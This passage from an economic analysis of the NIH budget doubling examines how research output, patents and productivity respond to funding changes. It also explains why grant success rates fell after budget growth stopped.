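| Average of 1997–98 to average of 2004–05 | 5.9% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The same, articles from universities only | 6.9% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the NIH caused all of the growth in articles. A fairer method is to compare output and funding with their earlier trends. By 2003 the budget was about 49% larger, after adjusting for consumer price inflation, than if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. Sachs's count of neuron papers was about 4% above its earlier trend by 2005, which gives an elasticity of 0.1. The elasticity is negative if other American fields are used as the comparison, because their output grew faster.

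The data can rule out a large, quick response. With an elasticity of 1, the extra funding would have raised output by about 49%, which would be obvious in any of these counts. An elasticity of 0.3 would have raised it by about 13%, which would probably still be visible. An elasticity of 0.1 would have raised it by only 4%, but the count of biomedical articles rose by 7.5% in 2003, fell by 3.7% in 2004 and rose by 10.1% in 2005, so the counts can't distinguish an elasticity of 0.2 from zero.

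The response of NIH-funded research alone could have been larger. *Provenance and Funding of Extremely Cited Biomedical Articles* reports that about 126,000 PubMed papers listed NIH support in 2003 and 2004, or 63,000 a year. The NSF counted about 107,000 American biomedical articles a year then. The two databases differ in coverage, so these figures suggest only that the NIH supported roughly half of American biomedical output. If it supported half in 1998 and all later growth came from that half, the elasticity for NIH-supported papers would be between 0.2 and 0.4.

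Lerchenmueller's declines of 14% and 16% measure a change in the advantage of winning a grant, so they do not belong in this range. But among the scientists he followed, an extra $100,000 a year in grant funding was associated with 6% more papers. For an average grant of about $290,000, that is an elasticity of roughly 0.17, which is comparable. This may overstate the effect of funding, since reviewers may give larger grants to people who would have published more anyway.

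Forecasts that count researcher-years depend on output per researcher, not per dollar. For each 1% increase in funding, the number of academic life scientists with doctorates grew by about 0.30% and the number of articles from universities by about 0.13%, or a little over 0.4% more papers for each 1% more researchers. Papers per researcher fell by about 8%.

That fall may have little to do with how quickly the workforce grew. The National Science Foundation also found a slight drop in life science papers per researcher over a longer period and warned that it did not necessarily mean researchers had become less productive. One reason was that collaboration was growing, and dividing credit for each paper among more institutions lowers the count per person. If the trend Javitz and colleagues measured between 1990 and 2001 applied to biomedicine, the same resources would have produced about 11%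 fewer papers after five years even without a surge. In that case, the researchers added by the doubling could have been about as productive as those already there.

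## What other studies find per extra research dollar

American article counts are too noisy for economists to distinguish a short-run elasticity of 0.2 from zero, and the doubling happened only once. Economists have better evidence on smaller changes in funding, because they can compare scientists or fields that received extra money with similar ones that did not. Their estimates can be right even where they seem to conflict, because the studies measure different things. A study of individual applicants found that an NIH grant adds about one paper in five years, while a study of the whole American economy found that government research repays its cost several times over.

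*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry from 1990 to 2009, noted that researchers have differed on the right unit to measure. Comparing individual scientists shows how one more grant affects its holder while the rest of the research system stays the same. Comparing fields also captures benefits to other laboratories and to companies, but a field with more money can still hire people from neighboring fields. When a whole country spends more at once, laboratories have fewer places to hire from, and pay may rise for everyone. Some of these effects raise the return and others lower it, so an estimate for a single grant or field is a poor guide to the return at a larger scale.

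### One more grant

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used administrative records of all the training and standard grant proposals submitted to the NIH between 1980 and 2000. They compared the later publications of applicants who scored just above the funding line with those of applicants just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. Winning a grant added only about one publication over the next five years.

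*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) puts the average NIH grant between 1980 and 2005 at about $1.6 million in 2010 dollars. One additional paper seems very little for that much money. The first-time R01 winners whom Lerchenmueller followed published about 18 papers in five years, so one more would be an increase of about 6%.

But a losing applicant doesn't usually close the laboratory. Some revise the proposal and win a year later, and others find money from a foundation or another agency. If money worth one grant produces p papers, and losers replace a share s of it, then

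measured effect = (1 − s) × p.

Jacob and Lefgren could not observe the outside funding that rejected applicants obtained, and warned that their estimate was probably too low as a result. A measured effect of one paper could mean that a grant's worth of money produces one paper, if rejected applicants replace none of the money, or four papers, if they replace three-quarters of it.

When a losing applicant gets a foundation's money, the foundation has less for other researchers, and the comparison does not count the papers they would have written. The national effect of adding one grant may therefore be closer to p than to (1 − s) × p. Displacement seems not to be a problem for whole universities, since *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D* found that federal grants attracted outside money.

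Counting only the applicant's own papers can also miss work by others in the laboratory. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* compared laboratories with themselves before and after they received funding. Its estimates of the direct effect, excluding effects that spread to other people, are similar to those from other study designs. They could be too high if the NIH can identify laboratories that are about to become more productive, or if funding lets a laboratory hire better people. According to the study, a laboratory that expands rapidly may also have to hire less able people, which would matter more in a national surge, when many laboratories are hiring at once.

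The effect of a grant also depends on who gets it. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey in which research-active professors at roughly 150 American institutions reported how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. Professors who expect to achieve more with extra funding should be willing to give up more salary for it, so their answers give a rough measure of how productive they think they are.

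Within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, the ratio was about 29. Bertolotti and colleagues calculated that allocating existing money and time better could raise scientific output by about 160%. They regard these figures as upper bounds because the survey offered only hypothetical choices and the answers reflect professors' beliefs about themselves.

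This work might seem to show that a researcher's output grows less than proportionately with funding, but the model assumes that rather than estimating it. In the model, a researcher who doubles both funding and research time doubles output, so doubling the money alone must achieve less. A common formula with this property is

output = A × funding^γ × time^(1 − γ),

where A is the researcher's productivity and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of funding. If γ were 0.4 (an invented value), doubling the funding without adding any hours would raise output by 32%.

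For science as a whole, Bertolotti and colleagues find nearly the opposite. In their simulation, raising total funding by 40% without changing how it is allocated would also increase output by about 160%, which implies an elasticity of 2.8. They attribute this large response partly to differences between researchers and partly to changes in how researchers use their time. An elasticity that high is very hard to reconcile with the doubling, when the NIH budget grew by two-thirds in real terms and the number of biomedical articles grew by 4%. Their survey is more useful as evidence that the choice of recipients can matter as much as the size of the budget.

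### More money for one field

The best evidence on whole fields comes from Azoulay and colleagues, who studied how NIH funding affects the number of patents that drug and biotechnology companies obtain. They sorted grants into research areas by disease, based on which institute funded the grant, and by scientific approach, based on which study section scored it. Cancer research on cell signaling, for example, is one area. Their data include 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and almost 316,000 life science patents issued by 2012.

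Azoulay and colleagues first traced grants to the papers that acknowledge them, and then to the patents that cite those papers. This method can find benefits in unexpected places and after any delay. However, a company might have developed the same invention with its own money if the NIH had not paid for the research. They therefore also counted all private patents that draw on similar research, whoever funded it, because that total would not rise if public money only replaced private money.

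Areas with more funding may also be more promising, in which case they would produce more patents anyway. Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for funding that areas received by luck. Each institute merges the rankings from many study sections before it funds proposals, so two areas with equally good proposals near the funding line can receive different amounts.

For example, suppose ten cancer proposals fall near the funding line, five on cell signaling and five on tumor physiology, and each asks for $2 million. If half of the ten win, each area should expect $5 million. If the winners are two cell signaling proposals and three tumor physiology proposals, cell signaling gets $4 million, which is $1 million less than expected, and tumor physiology gets $6 million, which is $1 million more. The actual analysis used the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's funding line and adjusted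 for their scores.

An extra $10 million produced 2.7 more private patents, an elasticity of 0.44. The average area received about $41 million a year, so a 10% increase would lead to about one more patent on top of the usual 25. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to more than five patents. A simpler comparison, which uses all differences in funding and adjusts for trends in each disease and each scientific approach, gives 3.6 patents and an elasticity of 0.59, with a proportionally much smaller margin of error.

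The lower figure may be partly because the money was unexpected. Scientists who expect funding for an area to grow can start new projects or enter the area in advance, which they can't do with a windfall. Azoulay and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the gap, though the gap could easily be due to chance.

Much of the benefit of funding research on one disease went to other diseases. In separate estimates, $10 million in funding led to 1.4 more patents for the disease it was meant for and 2.2 more for others. A study that looked only at the effect of cancer funding on cancer drugs would miss more than half of these additional patents.

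The benefits were also slow to arrive. Ten years after the NIH awarded them, only 20% of grants from the early 1980s had produced research that a patent cited, though the share for grants from the early 1990s was on course to reach almost 40%. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5% of grants had contributed research to a patent on an approved drug. The doubling would therefore have led to almost no new drugs by 2005, however well the NIH had spent the money.

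Azoulay and colleagues estimate that each $10 million of funding led to roughly $14 million to $28 million in drug sales. Sales don't measure profits or improvements in health, so the study gives no overall rate of return.

An elasticity of 0.44 or 0.59 for one area cannot simply be applied to the whole NIH. When one area gets a windfall, another gets less, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a larger total budget. The area with more money can hire a postdoc whom the other can no longer afford. If every area received 10% more, they would all be competing for postdocs at the same time.

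### A change in national funding

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the effect of larger national research budgets. They identified 257 large changes in research funding in the postwar budgets of five federal agencies, including the NIH, NASA and the Defense Department, and read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why each had happened. They excluded 46 that responded to recessions, inflation or other short-run pressures, because the state of the economy might itself affect later productivity. They also adjusted for earlier productivity, stock prices in research-heavy industries and other signs that growth was already coming.

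They then followed the economy for 15 years after each unexpected change. The next table shows what happened after increases in nondefense research funding. The effect sizes are for an increase that raises the government's R&D capital by 1% at its peak. R&D capital is the value of past research spending, minus an allowance for knowledge that has become obsolete.

| Outcome | When it rose | Largest rise |
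|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers in the country | 3 to 8 years later | 0.5% |
| New doctorates in science and engineering | From 7 or 8 years later | More than 1% |
| Patents, weighted by their value to investors | 7 to 13 years later | 2% |
| Business productivity | 8 to 15 years later | 0.2% |

Spending barely changed for the first year and a half and took about six years to peak. The wait for new doctorates fits the length of an American PhD plus some time for universities to receive the money. The number of researchers also rose, and because it is a national total, public money must have added researchers and not just moved them between employers, though the number later fell back. Private R&D capital rose by up to 20 cents for each extra federal dollar.

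Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that 1% more government R&D capital directly raises business productivity by about 0.11%. This is lower than the 0.2% in the table because states and cities also built more schools, roads and other infrastructure after research funding rose, and the lower figure excludes the likely effect of that building. The annual return then follows from

return = elasticity × (GDP ÷ R&D capital).

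Government R&D capital has averaged about 6% of GDP, so the return is 0.11 ÷ 0.06, or a little over 180% a year. The more reliable versions of the calculation give returns of about 140% to 210%, so an additional dollar of R&D capital adds about $1.40 to $2.10 to GDP each year if the government maintains it. About 16% of the capital becomes obsolete each year, and replacing it reduces the net return by about 16 percentage points.

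These estimates are far higher than most for private research. One possible reason is that a third of federal nondefense research money goes to basic research, compared with 6% of private research money, and basic findings can be useful to many companies. The estimates for defense research show no lasting effect on productivity, but they are too imprecise to rule one out.

NASA accounts for the largest share of the additional money, followed by the NIH, and much of the evidence comes from the space race. Leaving out NASA hardly changes the elasticity, but the confidence interval widens from 0.09–0.15 to 0.08–0.20. In a version that estimates defense and nondefense research separately, the result without NASA is too uncertain to be useful. Fieldhouse and Mertens do not report a separate return for the NIH doubling.

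Their method assumes that a 50% increase has ten times the effect of a 5% increase, so it can't show whether a rapid expansion is less productive than a gradual one, which was Freeman and Van Reenen's concern.

### The 2009 stimulus

The NIH had a second surge during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 gave the agency $8.2 billion for additional research, according to *National Institutes of Health* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. The NIH had $10.4 billion in stimulus money in all to spend over two years, and about $9 billion of it went to grants for 21,581 projects. The $10.4 billion equaled 38% of the agency's 2003 budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded this surge because Congress was responding to the recession.

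The government wanted the stimulus money to create jobs as well as findings. The NIH estimated that it had created or preserved about 50,000 jobs, or roughly five per million dollars, including about 5,000 summer jobs for students and science teachers. Chhabra, Levenstein and Owen-Smith, whose work appears in IRIS's *Federal R&D Boosts Local Economic Development* (2018), found 27 additional jobs per million dollars over five years in the counties that received any of the stimulus money for science. Neither figure measures research output, and the two are hard to compare because the second covers other agencies as well as the NIH and can include jobs in shops and restaurants near a university.

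*Which extramural scientists were funded by the US National Institutes of Health* classified about 13,000 principal investigators by their earlier funding. Only about 3,000 were new or would otherwise have lost their NIH support. The other 10,000 received most of the money, on top of grants they already had. The study concluded that the stimulus was still more efficient than the doubling at creating principal investigators, but the gain did not last.

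The extra projects seem to have been weaker than the usual ones. *Project Selection in NIH* compared projects added by the stimulus with projects funded from the NIH's regular budget. The regular projects produced more papers on average, and those papers were more influential. They were also more likely to produce the most influential papers. Stimulus projects had only two years of funding, which may explain part of the gap.

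This fits the evidence on peer review scores. Azoulay and colleagues found that, among funded proposals within 25 places of the funding line, ranking 25 places higher was associated with less than 0.2 of an extra paper, on an average of about seven, and even that difference could be due to chance. But they cite a study by Li and Agha (2017) that looked at all funded grants and found that better scores were associated with better results. A small budget increase can therefore pay for projects almost as good as those just above the line. A large one funds projects further down the list, so its average project is likely to be worse.

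### What cuts would cost

If extra money produces extra research, cuts should reduce it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat (2025) asked which new drugs might have been at risk if the NIH had been 40% smaller between 1980 and 2007. They used peer review scores to identify the bottom 40% of grants, which a smaller NIH would presumably have rejected, and looked for links between those grants and drugs approved since 2000. According to Clancy's summary, *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, fourteen drugs had patents that directly acknowledged one of the grants, and more than half of all the drugs had patents that cited at least one paper the grants funded.

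This result shows how widely companies use research from lower-ranked grants, but not how many drugs would be lost if those grants were cut. The average life science patent cites about 14 papers, according to Azoulay and colleagues. If each paper had only a 5% chance of coming from a grant in the bottom 40%, a patent with 14 citations would have a 51% chance of citing at least one such paper (1 − 0.95^14). The company may not have needed that paper. On the other hand, citations miss the scientists who trained on these grants and later worked for drug companies.

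The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH* (2025) estimates the effect of a permanent 10% cut in the money the NIH gives outside researchers for work that comes before clinical trials. After 12 years, the cut would reduce the number of drugs ready for a first trial in humans by 4.5%. Drugs take about seven more years to pass through trials and gain approval, so the full effect on the market would appear only in the third decade.

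The office expects about 44 new drugs a year without the cut, or 440 a decade. The table divides each loss, as a percentage of that number, by the 10% cut to get an elasticity.

| Decade after the cut | Drugs lost | Share of expected drugs | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| Second | 9 | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Third | 20 | 4.5% | 0.45 |

The office's final elasticity is almost the same as the 0.44 for private patents, but the two figures are not independent, because the office based its estimate on the study that produced the 0.44 and four others. The office also did not consider how drug companies might respond. They could take over some of the abandoned research or, if they depend on public findings, do less of their own.

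Members of Congress had also asked about cuts of 35% to 38%. The Congressional Budget Office answered that it had not yet assessed whether past evidence could support an estimate for changes that large. It mentioned the doubling and a 5% cut in 2013 as the main precedents. Multiplying the 10% result by 3.5 would give a loss of about 16%, but this assumes that the last grants cut are no better than the first and that laboratories can shrink by a third as smoothly as by a tenth.

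### How weak responses and high returns fit together

The next table sets the main estimates side by side, with the article counts from the doubling for comparison.

| Level | Change in funding | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scientist | Narrowly winning an NIH grant | Own papers | 5 years | About 1 more |
| One research area | $10 million more | Private patents | Any delay, up to 2012 | 2.7 more (elasticity 0.44) |
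| Country | The doubling | American biomedical articles | 5 to 7 years | Elasticity of about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Country | 2009 stimulus | Principal investigators with NIH grants | About 2 years | 3,000 more, soon lost |
| Country | 10% less for early-stage research | New drugs | First decade | Elasticity of 0.02 |
| Country | 10% less for early-stage research | New drugs | Third decade | Elasticity of 0.45 |
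| Country | 1% more government R&D capital | Business productivity | 8 to 15 years | Elasticity of 0.11, return of 140% to 210% |

In the last row, the elasticity of 0.11 and the return of 180% describe the same result. One percent of the government's R&D capital is worth only about 0.06% of GDP, so if adding that much raises GDP by 0.11% a year, the annual return is about 180%. The doubling could likewise have raised biomedical output by much less than 66% and still have been worth the money, if biomedical findings are valuable enough. Someone forecasting how quickly a field will advance needs the elasticity, because the return can be high even when extra funding raises output only slightly.

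Timing also explains part of the difference. The number of new doctorates rises only seven or eight years after funding does, and new drugs take longer. A study that stops after five years will miss most of the benefits, and one that counts only biomedical papers will also miss the benefits that appear in companies' products.

Delay makes research less valuable but need not make it a bad investment. With a discount rate of 7%, Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate that each dollar of additional government research is worth about $7.40 in GDP:

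1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) = 7.4,

where 1.71 is their preferred estimate of the annual return, as a fraction, and 0.16 is the rate at which the knowledge becomes obsolete. If all the benefits arrived ten years later than this formula assumes, they would be worth about half as much, or $3.80. That is still a good return, even though a study of the first ten years would find no benefit at all.

None of this shows that five years was a sensible pace for the doubling. The long-run estimates average over many changes in funding and can't separate the effect of more money from the effect of receiving it suddenly. They also depend on funding that lasted. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, spending typically rose for six years after an increase in appropriations and did not fall below its old path until year ten or twelve. By then, many of the new students had finished their doctorates and could find work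 in research.

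## What happened when growth stopped

The NIH's purchasing power began to shrink almost as soon as the doubling ended. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, the budget rose by 3% in fiscal 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, fell by 0.1% in 2006 and did not change in 2007. Adjusted for biomedical research prices (the BRDPI), the 2007 budget was worth 10.9% less than the 2004 budget. Adjusted for consumer prices, it was worth 6.6% less. Elias Zerhouni, then the NIH's director, said that even in the worst scenario people had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

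Funding stayed tight for about a decade. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* (Garrison and Ley, 2022) puts the 2013 budget at $29.3 billion, only $2.1 billion above its 2003 level and 21.7% below it after inflation. The inflation-adjusted budget was still about 31% higher than in 1998, so the Wilson Quarterly's *The Research Boomerang* (2009) exaggerated when it said the doubling led to less biomedical research.

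Had the NIH budget kept growing at its pre-1998 pace, it would have been about 45% larger in 2009 than in 1998, after adjusting for consumer prices. Freeman and Van Reenen cited a projection that the 2009 budget would be 13.4% below its 2004 peak, which works out at about 52% above 1998. Leaving aside the temporary stimulus money, the annual budget after eleven years of boom and stagnation would have been only about 5% larger than under steady growth, although scientists had much more money in the years between.

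### Why new awards fall when a budget stops growing

New grants can become much scarcer even if the budget does not shrink, because most of the NIH's money goes to projects already under way. The NIH is not legally required to pay the later yearly instalments of a grant, but the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* notes that it has renewed most grants for their full term. Berg, who directed one of the NIH's institutes from 2003 to 2011, put the renewal rate at 98% to 99% in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*. He estimated that these commitments take up about three-quarters of grant money before a fiscal year begins.

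Suppose that every grant lasts four years and costs the same each year, and that the whole budget goes to grants. If the budget has been growing at a rate g, and new awards with it, then new awards take up this share of the budget:

share = 1 ÷ [1 + 1/(1+g) + 1/(1+g)² + 1/(1+g)³].

The four terms in the brackets stand for this year's new grants and those of the three previous years. During the doubling the NIH budget grew by an average of 14.7% a year, which gives a share of about 30%. Once the budget is flat, the only money for new awards comes from grants that have just ended. Those grants date from a time when the budget was much smaller, and they free only 20% of it. New awards therefore fall by a third:

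fall in the first flat year = 1 − 1/(1+g)³ = 34%.

The table continues the example, with the budget set at 100 from the last year of growth onward.

| Year | Owed to existing grants | Left for new awards | New awards compared with the last year of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 69.6 | 30.4 | |
| First flat year | 79.9 | 20.1 | −34% |
| Second flat year | 76.9 | 23.1 | −24% |
| Third flat year | 73.5 | 26.5 | −13% |
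| Fourth flat year | 69.6 | 30.4 | 0% |

In the fifth flat year new awards drop to 20.1 again, and the cycle repeats every four years around an average of 25. Real grants vary in length, which would make the cycle less distinct. In this example, the NIH would have needed another 10% increase to make as many new awards as in the last year of the boom. It actually got 3%, which in the example would have cut new awards by 24%.

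The actual number of new R01 awards fell by 20%, from 4,526 in 2003 to 3,612 in 2006. This drop is close to the example in size but not in timing. Including renewals, R01 and equivalent awards were down 6% in the first year, 13% by the second and 19% by the third, whereas in the example the worst year comes first and a recovery follows.

How the NIH spent the added money may be part of the explanation. Berg's own model, which also assumes four-year grants, matches the number of awards well in most years but fits worst between 2000 and 2006. Berg attributed the poor fit to large team projects, often costing several million dollars each, which many institutes started in the middle of the doubling. These projects kept the number of ordinary awards from rising as fast as the budget. Rising prices also help explain why no recovery came, since a budget that is flat in dollars pays for fewer grants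 each year.

The average new R01 rose by 4% from 2003 to 2006, to $359,911, while research prices rose by about 13%. The typical new award therefore bought about 8% less in 2006 than in 2003, and the number of awards also fell. Freeman and Van Reenen wrote that the NIH maintained the real value of awards over these three years, but their own table doesn't support this.

NIH was able to move some money from existing grants to new ones. In 2006 it cut the instalments on continuing grants by 2.35% and used the savings for new investigators. In 2007 it reduced funding for existing projects again, and new R01 awards recovered to 3,961.

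### Fewer awards, more applications

Success rates fell much further than the number of awards. The next table uses the appendix to Freeman and Van Reenen's paper, which covers R01 and equivalent grants. (The main table in their paper gives a first-time success rate of 21.3% for 1998, but this is the 1997 figure.)

| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate, first-time applicants | Success rate, previously funded applicants |
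|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 22.7% | 35.0% |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 2004 | 27,654 | 7,035 | 16.8% | 29.9% |
| 2005 | 28,540 | 6,489 | 15.8% | 26.1% |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 14.7% | 23.6% |

Newcomers had a lower success rate throughout, but the rate fell slightly more for experienced scientists, by a third compared with 28% for newcomers. The overall rate fell from 30.2% to 20.7%. If scientists had submitted only as many applications in 2006 as in 2003, it would have fallen to 24.5%, so the growth in applications accounts for about 40% of the drop.

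Grant applications rose by less than 3% a year from 1998 to 2002, then by 11% in 2003 and 12% in 2004, just as funding stopped growing. By then, scientists whom universities had hired during the boom were ready to apply for their own grants. Rejected applicants could also reapply, which added to the next year's applications.

Berg found the pattern regular enough to forecast applications using only the inflation-adjusted budgets of the previous two years. The forecast assumes that applications rise faster after budget growth slows. Combined with the arithmetic of grant commitments, it produces success rates that correlate with the actual ones at 0.83 and reproduces the sharp drop after 2003. It has been less accurate recently, predicting large increases in applications from 2022 that did not occur at the time.

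### When it pays to apply twice

Many scientists wrote more proposals as grants became scarcer, although people ordinarily offer less of something when the reward for it falls. Freeman and Van Reenen built a small model to explain this.

In the model, each scientist wants one grant and can submit no proposals, one or two. Let p be the chance that a proposal wins, V the value of a grant to the scientist and c the cost of writing a proposal. The expected gains are

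one proposal: pV − c
two proposals: [1 − (1 − p)²]V − 2c.

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two wins. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that a second proposal is worth writing when

p(1 − p) > c/V.

The left side is the chance that the first proposal fails and the second succeeds, the only case where the second matters. It is small when p is near 0, because both will probably fail, and when p is near 1, because the first will probably succeed.

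If a grant is worth ten times the cost of a proposal (V/c = 10), the condition becomes p(1 − p) > 0.1, which gives the following choices.

| Chance that one proposal wins | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Don't apply |
| 10% to 11.3% | One proposal |
| 11.3% to 88.7% | Two proposals |
| Above 88.7% | One proposal |

A leading scientist with a 95% chance of winning a grant gains less than 5 percentage points by writing a second proposal, which is worth about half the effort. If tougher competition cuts the chance to 80%, a second proposal adds 16 points and is worth 1.6 times the effort. So when grants become scarcer, some of the best scientists start submitting two proposals. Weaker ones stop applying because their chance falls below the 10% that would justify the effort.

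The extra proposals can make everyone worse off. Suppose that 100 equally good scientists compete for 30 grants, again with V/c = 10. If each submits one proposal, each has a 30% chance of winning and an expected gain of 2c. If each submits two, 30 still win, but the expected gain falls to c and the success rate per proposal falls to 15%. No scientist gains by going back to one proposal while the others submit two, because a single proposal would then have only a 16% chance. A falling success rate can therefore reflect wasted effort as well as lost grants.

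NIH data show the same behavior. The average new R01 took 1.7 submissions in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007, and the share of winners who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 51% to 28%. Most of these repeat submissions were revisions that answered reviewers' criticisms, which the model leaves out. Revision may improve a project, but it can also delay it by a year. Freeman and Van Reenen also worried that scientists who are busy writing proposals have less time to review their colleagues' proposals, and that they may choose safe topics to please reviewers.

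The National Science Foundation ran into the same problem by making its awards larger. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72% and the number of awards by only 13%, partly so that scientists would spend less time writing proposals. But competitive proposals rose from 19,935 to 31,514, and the average winner submitted 2.2 proposals per award, up from 1.7. The model also predicts this, since a larger V makes a second proposal worthwhile for more people.

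The model's prediction that scarcer grants discourage some scientists from applying fits the NIH less well. The number of people applying for R01 and equivalent grants rose by 15% between 2003 and 2006, which accounts for about four-fifths of the growth in applications. Some were probably repeat applicants, such as scientists who failed in 2004 and reapplied in 2005, whom the yearly counts don't show separately. Others had entered the field during the boom, whereas the model assumes a fixed pool of scientists.

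### Laboratories, postdocs and the age at first grant

The NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their principal investigators. Outside the agency, Freeman and Van Reenen described pressure on laboratories to cut staff and found that the numbers of senior faculty and postdocs effectively stopped growing. The end of budget growth mainly hurt people who had trained or opened laboratories during the boom. A scientist who won a first grant in 2002, for example, had to apply to renew it in about 2006, when the success rate for R01 renewals had dropped from 49% to 35% in three years.

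Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, reported that about 60,000 people applied for NIH research project grants in the five years to 2003, and almost 90,000 in the five years to 2015. The number who won at least one grant stayed at about 27,500, so the share of applicants who succeeded fell from about 46% to 31%. These figures count each person once per five-year period, so repeat applications do not inflate them.

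The doubling's share of the crowding is hard to determine. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, whereas Freeman and Van Reenen thought 20% to 30% could expect positions in academic research in the 2000s. But the number of postdocs had been rising quickly since the early 1980s, much faster than the number of tenure-track jobs. The doubling added people, many of them from abroad, to an already large pool competing for those jobs.

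The rising age at which scientists win their first R01 is an even clearer case of a trend that predates the doubling. The average was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen attributed the rise to the way research is organized, with older scientists holding the grants and younger ones working for them as postdocs, and explicitly not to the doubling. They criticized the NIH for not using the doubling money to change this. Kwon's *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* reported a similarly long decline in the number of grant holders under 46, between 1982 and 2014.

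The squeeze after 2003 does not appear to have pushed the average age at first award up much further. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives an average of 43.1 and a median of 42 for fiscal 2025. The average is almost the same as twenty years earlier, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of grants. The averages also leave out people who gave up before winning a grant.

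Doctors' careers followed the budget more closely. Garrison and Ley describe a long decline in the number of doctors entering research, which paused during the doubling. When budgets fell behind research costs, doctors' participation declined again relative to that of PhDs. The share of new medical students with a strong interest in research also rose sharply during the doubling. When large budget increases returned, the share of new students planning to do some research who wanted it to be a significant or full-time part of their careers rose from 42.9% in 2017 to 47.1% in 2020. Doctors can earn a good living without research, so their choices may be unusually sensitive to its prospects. But these are comparisons over time, and student debt and hospital finances were changing too.

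### Had biomedicine come to depend on growth?

Bourne argued that biomedicine was "addicted to expansion" long before the doubling began in 1998, and that a few flat budgets only revealed the problem. The NIH budget grew by about 9% a year between 1970 and 1998, and universities came to rely on that growth. They hired investigators and built laboratories, and the new investigators took on trainees, many of whom later wanted laboratories of their own.

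The commitment arithmetic gives this argument some support. With growth of 9% a year, new awards take 28% of the budget, and they fall by 23% in the first year without growth. The doubling raised that fall to 34%. By this measure, two-thirds of the shock would have followed from an abrupt end to the ordinary growth of the previous three decades. (These are growth rates in dollars, and some of the 9% only covered inflation.)

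Bourne proposed separating the amount of research from the number of people in training. Laboratories would hire more permanent staff scientists and fewer trainees. Training grants would pay for all PhD students, so a professor could not use a new research grant to add students. Postdocs would last no more than five years. This system could expand without creating as many future applicants, though permanent staff cost more than students and are harder to lay off when a grant ends.

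Garrison and Ley report that the NIH budget grew from $30.3 billion in 2015 to $41.4 billion in 2020, or about 6.5% a year. This partly contradicts Bourne, who expected funding to contract and thought it delusional to hope for a return to regular 9% increases. Berg's figures show that the success rate for research project grants fell from above 30% to 20% or less within a couple of years of the doubling and has stayed close to that level despite the later budget increases.

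Bourne's feedback loop would produce this result, but a simpler explanation is that far more people were applying for a budget that, after inflation, had only recovered to nearly its 2003 level. The recovery was therefore not a test of what happens when funding grows faster than the number of applicants.

Wahls put more of the blame on how the NIH divides its money. In 2015, a tenth of funded investigators received 40% of research project funding. A first R01 typically led to about five publications, while the same sum spent on an investigator's third grant led to about one more publication. Wahls proposed giving every funded investigator between $200,000 and $800,000 a year, which would free enough money to support about 10,500 more people at $400,000 each.

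Adding them to the 27,500 winners would raise the five-year success rate from 31% to about 42%, still below the 46% rate in 2003. Wahls accepted that limits alone would not be enough and wanted Congress to restore the budget to at least its 2003 purchasing power. Both changes would help current applicants, but neither would stop the newly funded laboratories from training more applicants, which was Bourne's point.

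### Paying for grants up front

In 2025 the NIH produced a similar squeeze, without any slowdown in its budget, by paying for many more multiyear grants in full at the start. From June it required half of the money left for new and renewed research project grants to go to such awards. The agency said its aim was flexibility, since a grant already paid for doesn't use money from later budgets.

In the first year, though, a four-year grant paid in full displaces three others of the same size, as Berg points out, because it uses as much money as four first instalments. Suppose that the budget is flat at 100, all grants last four years, and 25 is available for new awards. If the NIH spends half of that 25 on grants paid in full, the number of new awards falls by 38%. A year later the NIH owes fewer instalments, so new awards are only 6% below normal. In the third year they are 9% above it. They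 eventually return to normal, because four years of research cost the same no matter when the agency pays.

The actual shift was smaller, partly because it began late in the fiscal year. Still, NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that new and renewed R01-equivalent awards fell 21.8%, from 7,000 to 5,471, even though total spending on these grants rose 4.1%. Applications rose 12%, and the success rate fell from 18.7% to 13.0%. After the doubling, the number of awards took three years to fall by as much.

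A rough calculation from Berg's figures suggests that the NIH committed about $1 billion more in 2025 than in 2024 to years of grants beyond the first. That would have covered the first year of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 average research project grants, or about three-quarters of the 2,104-award decline. The rest of the decline may reflect larger awards and the disruption of that year, when the agency fell far behind in issuing grants and then rushed to spend its budget by the end of September.

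The NIH also reported which researchers lost out, as the next table shows for new R01-equivalent grants. Early-stage investigators are those who finished their training within the past ten years and have not yet held a major NIH grant.

| Career stage | Funded in 2024 | Funded in 2025 | Change | Share of applicants funded, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
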